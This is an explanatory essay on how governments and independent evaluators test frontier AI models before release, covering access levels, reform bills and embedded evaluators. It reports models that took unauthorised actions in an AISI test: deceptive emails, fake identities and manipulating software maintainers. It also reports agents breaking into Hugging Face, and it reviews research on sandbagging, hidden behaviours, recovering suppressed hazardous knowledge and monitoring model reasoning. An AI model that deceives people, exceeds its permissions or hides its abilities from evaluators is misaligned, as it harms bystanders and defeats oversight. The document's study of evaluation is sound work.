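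VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 3 December the New York Times reported that, some weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also asked that any further work be left to a small team coordinating closely with it. VandeHei could not determine whether all the companies complied.

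OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat and no effect on the new quantum-resistant standards. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

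Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial could be true even if the NSA had made such a request, since a pause in one field would not slow AI as a whole.

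Secrecy has a clear purpose here. VandeHei writes that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and the companies are responsible for their own security. In early December, the NSA also publicly urged organisations to move quickly to quantum-resistant encryption, sooner than the companies had expected. It would have had little reason to do that if it mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses, because each organisation that upgrades is one fewer target.

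An argument that the cryptographer Matthew Green made in July, quoted by Willison (2026), counts against a broad pause. The world is now replacing its old encryption, so Green thought this was the best possible time for AI to get good at attacking codes in public. Unless AI defeats every candidate, its attacks will weed out weak replacements and increase confidence in the rest. The HAWK result fits his argument well, because HAWK was still a proposal. The case for openness is weaker when the flaw is in encryption that people already rely on, as in the December statement.

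The second part of the request is harder to defend than the first. A pause withholds new attacks from everyone, but a team that coordinates with the NSA would let a code-breaking agency see them first. The agency might use that knowledge to speed up repairs or to read other countries' messages, and outsiders could not tell which. NIST, which sets US encryption standards and houses CAISI, could have shared the role, and it does no code-breaking of its own.

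### Who keeps the model and who gets the findings?

Some of the framework's rules on handling models have leaked. Nolan reports that developers should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that officials from several parts of the administration will review them. The government would hold the models in high-security environments and log access in detail. By testing a nearly finished model, officials learn what the public will get, but the developer has little time to fix serious problems.

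The leaked terms also limit employees' access during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's employees, in which case a company might have to restrict its own use of an unreleased model. That would be a significant new limit, because companies often use models internally before selling them. The terms could instead be referring to government employees, which would fit the order's concern with insider risk.

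Several basic questions remain open:

- **Where the model runs.** On the developer's servers, the company can cut off access but may see what officials are testing. A copy on a government system keeps the tests private, but gives thieves another place to steal the model from.
- **Which version officials get.** Public accounts of the framework do not settle whether the NSA gets reduced-safeguard models, as CAISI often does.
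- **What happens afterwards.** No published rule covers when the government must delete or return a copy once the 30-day window closes.

The AISI tests in which models attacked real people and organisations suggest that the rules also need to protect bystanders. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software. AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate failures, and it began building network controls and real-time monitoring. Most of the subjects in the American order concern the developer's secrets and property. A rule on "use" might also protect bystanders, but its text is not public.

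AISI's disclosure let other testers learn from the mistake. A similar accident during a classified American test might never become public.

The government's rules on sharing findings with developers have become looser. In 2024, according to a news report reposted on longform.social, CAISI's predecessor planned to work with its British counterpart to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. Under the 2026 order, officials share assessments only "as appropriate". They may have good reason to withhold details that would reveal a classified task. But a developer that learns only that its model is above the threshold doesn't know what to fix. Officials could usually describe the type of weakness without revealing the test that exposed it.

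### Can a developer refuse?

The order rules out a mandatory licence, yet Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The argument behind this charge has three premises:

1. The government has powers that could seriously harm a developer.
2. It would use them against a developer that refused testing, or developers have good reason to think so.
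3. The harm would be more than a major developer could accept.

If all three hold, access is voluntary on paper and mandatory in practice.

The government has power over AI developers because it is a large customer, helps choose the trusted partners, and can restrict exports, as it did to Anthropic's models in June. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company declined to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Courts can limit how the government uses these powers. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the Pentagon's action.

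It is less clear that officials would use them to punish a company for refusing testing. The Pentagon dispute was about what the military could do with Anthropic's models, which the company was already letting the government test. The dispute does show that at least one department will retaliate when a developer says no, which might be enough to worry other companies. But Meta had still not agreed to testing in late June despite pressure from the White House, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause after the cryptography request. There is no public record of a penalty in either case.

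The best evidence for Thierer's view came four months later, in December, when VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei did not name the models or the legal power involved. The companies may have complied because they feared reprisals, because they agreed with the officials, or because they worried about lawsuits if they released a model after a warning. Only fear of reprisals would support Thierer's argument, but any of the three would give the NSA something close to a veto.

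The harm a developer could accept depends on its business. Losing federal contracts would hurt a company that depends on defence work more than one that sells mostly to the public, while either could lose foreign customers because of export restrictions. Anthropic's case suggests that a leading developer can refuse the government something important and survive. The government also needs these companies. According to DiMolfetta, the NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models during the Pentagon dispute. The June directive encourages agencies to buy from several suppliers, which would weaken any one developer's bargaining position over time.

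The evidence shows that a developer can't predict the consequences of refusing, though it doesn't show that refusal is impossible. In that respect, developers may be worse off under the voluntary system than under a licensing law, which would normally have published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

### Proposals for reform

By 4 December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would replace much of this arrangement with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

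| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards, and power to block release |

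FRONTIER has changed since July. The original bill, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have set national standards to avoid different rules in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, so SAFE AI is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

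SAFE AI also goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. It is unclear whether the current framework restricts internal use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. These powers would make CAISI a regulator, and companies that now speak freely to its testers might become more guarded.

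All three bills would put the government's power over releases openly into law, which would answer the charge that access is secretly mandatory. They would also put a civilian department, Commerce, in charge, as Trahan wanted. But Commerce administers many of the country's export controls, so the same department could still both judge a developer's models and restrict its foreign sales. Commerce would also need either enough skilled staff to do without the NSA or rules for working with it.

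SAFE AI's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes two changes that the administration could make without Congress. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA, and the Defense Department would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess models before the agencies decide. The centres already have secure facilities, and restrictions on outside work mean they do not depend on money from AI developers. The Federation considers the added time and expense of an extra assessor manageable.

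The research centres would be well placed to catch technical errors. They would be less help with the NSA's conflict of roles, because they work under Defense Department contracts and already have relationships with the agencies they would be checking. A centre that depends on the department for funding may hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is wrong. The agencies would also keep the final decision under the Federation's plan, so a centre's disagreement would matter mainly if someone outside the government could read it.

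## How much access does an independent evaluator need?

An evaluator can sometimes show that a model is dangerous after a few days of ordinary use, because one successful demonstration is enough. Showing that a model is safe takes more time and often deeper access, because the evaluator has to convince people that it hasn't missed anything. Evaluators and developers disagree about how much more access is needed.

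### AL1, AL2 and AL3

Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels in January 2026 because evaluators, companies and regulators had no common way to describe the access an evaluator had received. Each level includes everything in the one below it. In the table, a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and the system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

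| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, checkpoints, safety classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning on any data, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, the classifiers' responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the classifiers themselves |
| Information | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, the company's assertions about its own tests | How the company ran its tests, tool configurations and settings | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
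| Time before release | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

At AL1, an evaluator can find abilities that the model shows readily, and can compare its behaviour with and without safeguards. It can't rule out abilities that its prompts didn't bring out. Charnock and colleagues expect such an evaluator to find only obvious vulnerabilities. They put this partly down to a lack of time, but they give AL1 and AL2 the same 20-day minimum, so the two levels differ mainly in what the evaluator can do to the model.

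At AL2, the evaluator can train the model on examples of a dangerous task to see whether an ability is present but suppressed. Word probabilities show how close the model came to a correct answer, so the evaluator needs fewer samples. The classifiers' responses help the evaluator look for weak points in the safeguards. The evaluator still can't examine how the model reaches its answers, and must rely on the company's account of much of what happened in training.

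At AL3, the evaluator can study the model's internal workings and compare the company's claims with its full test records. Even this level of access can't settle every question, because researchers don't yet have reliable methods for reading a model's aims from its activations. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers.

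A developer can make up for the lack of some kinds of access by providing others. If it can offer only a short testing period, sharing the model's word probabilities lets the evaluator reach a statistically sound result sooner. But if an evaluator can only send prompts, full documentation won't help it much in finding a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Extra documents are also of little use if the evaluator has no time to read them.

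### How a test can miss a dangerous ability

A hypothetical example shows why time and reduced-safeguard models matter. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task, such as breaking into a certain kind of server, in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 0.95ⁿ. An evaluator that makes 20 attempts has a 36% chance of seeing only failures, and might conclude that the model can't do the task. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to 0.6%.

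Now suppose the evaluator has only the public version, whose safeguards block nine attempts in ten. The success rate it can observe drops from 5% to 0.5%, so it has a 61% chance of missing the ability in 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of missing the ability, safeguards off | Chance of missing the ability, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

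If the evaluator can run 20 attempts a day, 100 attempts with the safeguards off take one working week. To be about as sure with the safeguards on, it needs 1,000 attempts, which take ten weeks. Switching off the safeguards therefore helps this evaluator more than any extra time it is likely to get.

Safeguards also make a clean result less reassuring. After 100 failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the success rate with safeguards on is below about 3%. If the safeguards blocked nine attempts in ten, the model's underlying success rate could still be as high as 30%. The underlying rate is what matters if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights.

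In practice, attempts are rarely independent. A model may fail every time because the evaluator wrote a poor prompt or left out a tool the model needed, and repeating the same attempt won't reveal that. The evaluator has to notice the problem, rebuild the test and run it again. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to do this. If a model is hiding an ability, its success rate may stay close to zero however many ordinary prompts the evaluator tries.

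### Does deeper access change the findings?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on prompts alone, because prompts can prove that a failure exists but can't rule failures out. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, and the evaluator's choice of prompts biases the result. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

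Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With prompts alone, the auditor can only collect examples. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a simple program to guess from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program guesses no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally and so can't be adapting its answers to them.

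Casper and colleagues were reviewing other people's research, some of it on image-recognition systems. Later experiments tested the argument on language models more directly.

**Recovering suppressed knowledge.** In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make a small open-weight model from Meta "unlearn" biology that could help someone cause harm. This produced 64 versions of the model, and they added one that other researchers had published. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks, five that searched for effective prompts and six that altered the model's weights or activations.

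The model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology before unlearning and 26%, about what guessing would achieve, after the most successful unlearning method. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, while the best attack on the model's internals raised it to 66%. An evaluator who could only prompt the model would have reported that the knowledge was gone.

Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and a set of private prompt attacks from the UK's AISI on 60. The fine-tuning data included biology papers, so the models may have learned something new from it. But for six of the eight methods, a single training step raised scores by more than 25 percentage points, and one step is too little to teach a model much biology.

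The main limitation is that every model tested came from the same small original. The result's relevance to closed models is also less obvious, since customers can't alter their weights. Che and colleagues compare their method to designing a building for heavier loads than it will ever carry. Fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might achieve. Adding results from attacks on the models' internals only modestly improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would work, raising the correlation between prediction and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83.

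Evaluators call it sandbagging when a model underperforms on purpose. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers from AISI and other organisations. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging. The red team had trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To mislead the blue team, it had given the other three odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

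In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could prompt the models and read their activations, but couldn't train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

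Training was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct worked answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That may not matter for a capability test, because the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do.

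Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to restore in a password-locked model than in one that hides them for reasons of its own. Their method also needs a correct answer to train on, which an evaluator can write more easily for an exam question than for a long cyberattack.

**Finding hidden behaviours.** In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report results that are less favourable to white-box access. They trained 56 versions of a larger Meta model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and could submit ten guesses.

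With ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised that to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. A white-box method meant to make the models more honest reduced the agent's overall success to 22.3%.

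The winning tool still needs some special access, because a chat product doesn't let users switch off the chat format. A weak investigator may also have limited the white-box tools' results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or couldn't interpret. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models, and a stronger investigator might learn more from the same internals.

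All three experiments used models with flaws that researchers had planted, and the planting method can affect the result. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models with harmless planted quirks. One white-box tool, which reads the words forming in a model's middle layers, revealed the quirks better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Narrow training can also leave obvious traces in the activations, which makes a planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find. The AuditBench figures could therefore be too low or too high for a real frontier model.

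So far, the evidence for fine-tuning is stronger than the evidence for reading a model's internals. Fine-tuning, which falls under AL2, produced the clearest gains for both Che's and Taylor's teams. AL3 is plausibly better for finding hidden aims, but these experiments don't establish that.

### Matching access to the question

An evaluator checking for a dangerous capability needs to test the model at its strongest. That requires a helpful-only version with the classifiers off, the tools a capable attacker would use, permission to fine-tune, and enough time for many attempts. The evaluator usually doesn't need access to gradients.

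To test a model's safeguards, an evaluator needs the version the public will get, with all the safeguards switched on. It also needs the helpful-only version, to learn how much harm a successful bypass would allow. Details of the safeguards help it decide where to look for weaknesses. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers, along with the classifiers' design, scores and known weaknesses.

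Hidden aims are harder to test for, because a model that has them may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. For these tests, the evaluator benefits from the model's unedited reasoning, its activations, checkpoints that show when a behaviour first appeared, and control over the raw text the model reads. The evaluator also needs to know how the developer trained the model. If the developer rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, for example, that reasoning is poor evidence that the model has no hidden aims.

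A model's answers may have little bearing on whether a company's claims are true. If a developer says that it monitors its own AI agents, an evaluator has to examine the monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind of assessment, covering the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

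The pilot's case in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) depended on that information. METR concluded that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning would probably work. Some of its evidence came from experiments, including tests on four benchmarks without written reasoning and studies of how misleading such reasoning can be. But METR also relied on details of the models' architecture and on statements that the companies hadn't intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. To check those statements, METR would have needed training records, which few outsiders see. One METR researcher came closer to that access by working inside Anthropic for several weeks.

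### What the EU Code and AEF-1 require

The most detailed official rules on evaluator access are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models. Developers that sign it agree to take "appropriate" measures, defined as those "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing large-scale risks. A measure can qualify in one of three ways:

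- **Best practice** is what developers of such models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks.
- **State of the art** is the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.
- **More innovative** measures go further still.

Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. The Code itself has no access levels, so this is their interpretation, and a developer shouldn't assume that AL1 will satisfy the Code. The Code's opening recitals acknowledge that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, and Charnock and colleagues also accept that best practice may not be enough to comply. Another problem with using best practice as the standard is that developers' own habits determine it. If every company gave evaluators one week, they could argue that one week was best practice.

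The rule on evaluators instead requires "adequate" access, which can include activations, gradients, written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate". The developer may weigh the security risk when deciding how deep the access should go. The Code is more specific about time: it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, which makes a one-week test hard to defend.

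A developer can skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is no riskier than one the developer has already assessed. The developer can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The Code also covers testing after release, which gives evaluators time to find what a rushed test missed. Unless the model qualifies as no riskier than an earlier one, developers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable public version, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

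These rules are much looser than those for the Commission's own tests, for which it can demand everything a developer's employees can see. When the regulation on those tests was still a draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, supported this access because some large-scale risks don't show up in testing through an API. The same reasoning would apply to evaluators that developers choose, but the regulation doesn't cover them.

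According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations and requires enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics at issue. It recommends giving evaluators, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. The Forum also recommends fine-tuning access when customers will be able to fine-tune the model. AEF-1 therefore requires less access for a narrow claim than for a broad one. But the evaluator and the developer may disagree about how much access is enough, and the standard has no levels like AL1 to AL3 to resolve this.

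### What evaluators have received

In practice, evaluators have often had much less than 20 working days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects dates from reports by developers and evaluators, including dates for tests by SecureBio, which assesses biological risks.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
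| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release, preliminary results after three |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

Only the GPT-5 test reached the Code's 20 working days, and only if the count runs from the first checkpoint to the day before release. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given an outside evaluator longer than that. Five cases are too few to show what is typical, and all came before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers. The Commission also asked companies about evaluator access that month, so later tests may have been longer.

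Access has usually been shallow as well. Charnock and colleagues found that most outside evaluators could only send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The information that came with the model was limited and often impossible to verify. The METR pilot obtained much more information, but METR wasn't working to a launch date.

### Developers' objections

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, accepts that outside testing can confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise. But it recommends such testing only "where appropriate", and wants it to be secure and suited to its purpose.

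One objection is that deep access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more moderate. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor sees how the system behaves in practice, and leaves open when an audit needs more. The AuditBench results give this view some support for hidden behaviours, but Che and colleagues' results are strong evidence against relying on prompts to test for suppressed knowledge.

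Cost is a more practical concern. Company staff have to build the interface, answer the evaluator's questions and oversee security, and few have experience of this. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms such as AEF-1's to shorten negotiations. Costs should also be much lower after the first evaluation, since a company can reuse an interface for its next model.

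Delay is harder to avoid. A company that waits twenty working days, or four weeks, for the results may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. The model may also change so much in that time that the evaluator's report no longer describes the version on sale. Developers can reduce the delay by supplying checkpoints before training ends, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, and asking the evaluator to repeat its most important tests on the final version. The Code exempts models that are no riskier than earlier ones, so many minor updates avoid the delay. Testing internal models on a fixed schedule, as in METR's pilot, would also give evaluators more time without holding up a launch.

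The strength of the secrecy objection depends on what the evaluator receives. More time with a model reveals little about how the company built it. Word probabilities can reveal details of the model's architecture, gradients can reveal more, and a full account of the training data would be valuable to any competitor. Evaluators often work for several developers, so one could accidentally pass on what it learned from one developer to another.

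Casper and colleagues reply that evaluators can work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs their tests without letting them copy the weights. They also describe a system in which evaluators write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. Confidentiality contracts already bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to competitors, who regularly try to hire them.

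These replies work better for AL2 than for AL3. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for every white-box test. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy technology that might help is still too slow and cumbersome for routine use on large models. Until that changes, full white-box access will probably require evaluators to work on the developer's premises.

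## Can an evaluator be independent of the company that lets it in?

In the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Embedded evaluators work within a developer's offices and systems, in some cases with access close to an employee's, so they can examine much that a tester who can only use the model through an interface can't. But the developer chooses them, sets their terms and can end the arrangement, so readers of their reports have to judge whether the evaluators could have published a conclusion the developer disliked.

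An evaluator's independence depends on its funding, its staff's ties to the company, who decides what it examines and whether it can publish freely. An evaluator that needs the company's money may hesitate to offend it, and so may staff who have friends there or hope for a job. Even without these conflicts, an evaluator can miss something important if the company decides what it may examine. It may also find a serious problem but have to leave the evidence out of its report if the company restricts what it can publish. The access levels AL1 to AL3 don't measure any of these four factors.

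### Why evaluators moved inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three weaknesses of testing only the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before releasing it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Models may also notice they are being tested. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit if this argument is accepted. The incident does support the argument, though, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

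Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A company could keep this looser promise without letting evaluators work inside it.

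On 15 October Anthropic announced that a six-person team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team company equipment and office space. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would work inside OpenAI. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals.

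| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Sensitive information in set categories | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
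| Can the evaluator explain what it had to leave out? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes AI safety researchers who think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, and notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. But he also points out that OpenAI acted voluntarily and picked credible partners. Transluce expects a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

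### Money and staff ties

The harshest criticism of these arrangements appeared before either company had announced its terms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly on financial grounds. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which developers normally sell. Gyges doesn't suggest that METR would resell them, but says that tokens worth millions of dollars are still a form of support.

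Gyges also traces METR's donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient Giving supported the organisation that METR split off from. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

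METR's finances are stronger than this account implies. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. If the RAND grant is part of that total, it makes up about a seventh, so METR could lose it and continue. Free tokens are hard to avoid, since an evaluator has to run the model and most non-profits couldn't afford a large bill. The donors' investments are a harder problem, because METR's supporters may want AI companies to be safe and also hold shares that could lose value after a damaging report.

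Gyges makes a stronger case about personal ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants can't audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the same rules. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The review would cost little compared with METR's budget, and outsiders would no longer have to rely on METR's own account.

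Jobs create a similar conflict, because the people most qualified to evaluate a frontier developer are the people it most wants to hire. One member of the team behind METR's November assessment of Anthropic had received and declined a job offer from the company. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", a term that usually means a wait before someone can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluated.

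The conflict can extend to a whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to find and fix problems in training. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this arrangement to contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason to believe OpenAI's safety claims than a report written for outsiders would.

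Under Anthropic's standard for independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. It is easy to check whether an evaluator holds equity, but any embedded evaluator depends on the company for the access it needs to do its work.

### Who decides what to examine?

Transluce will study how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week project, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

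A developer has good reasons for some of this control. It needs to screen outsiders before giving them access to its most valuable files, and METR itself reported two security incidents earlier in 2026. But a company could also use screening to exclude a critic, or refuse a request because it expects an embarrassing answer. Transluce's main protection is that it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how that affected its conclusions. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

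METR has more freedom within a narrow area. In its first assessment at OpenAI, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR can set its own priorities, study saved versions of the model and search the monitoring records. But the agreement covers only that run, so even excellent work could miss OpenAI's worst problem if it is in a different one.

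Apollo's scope is the broadest of the four in that it covers most of a model's development, which makes a problem less likely to be missed between two assessments. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, so it knows the company's systems well but also has a relationship to protect.

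Employee-like access lets evaluators follow up a lead without negotiating for each document, which reduces the problem of scope but doesn't remove it. Midway through METR's autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject. The public knows about the cancellation because METR wrote about it.

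### Who decides what to publish?

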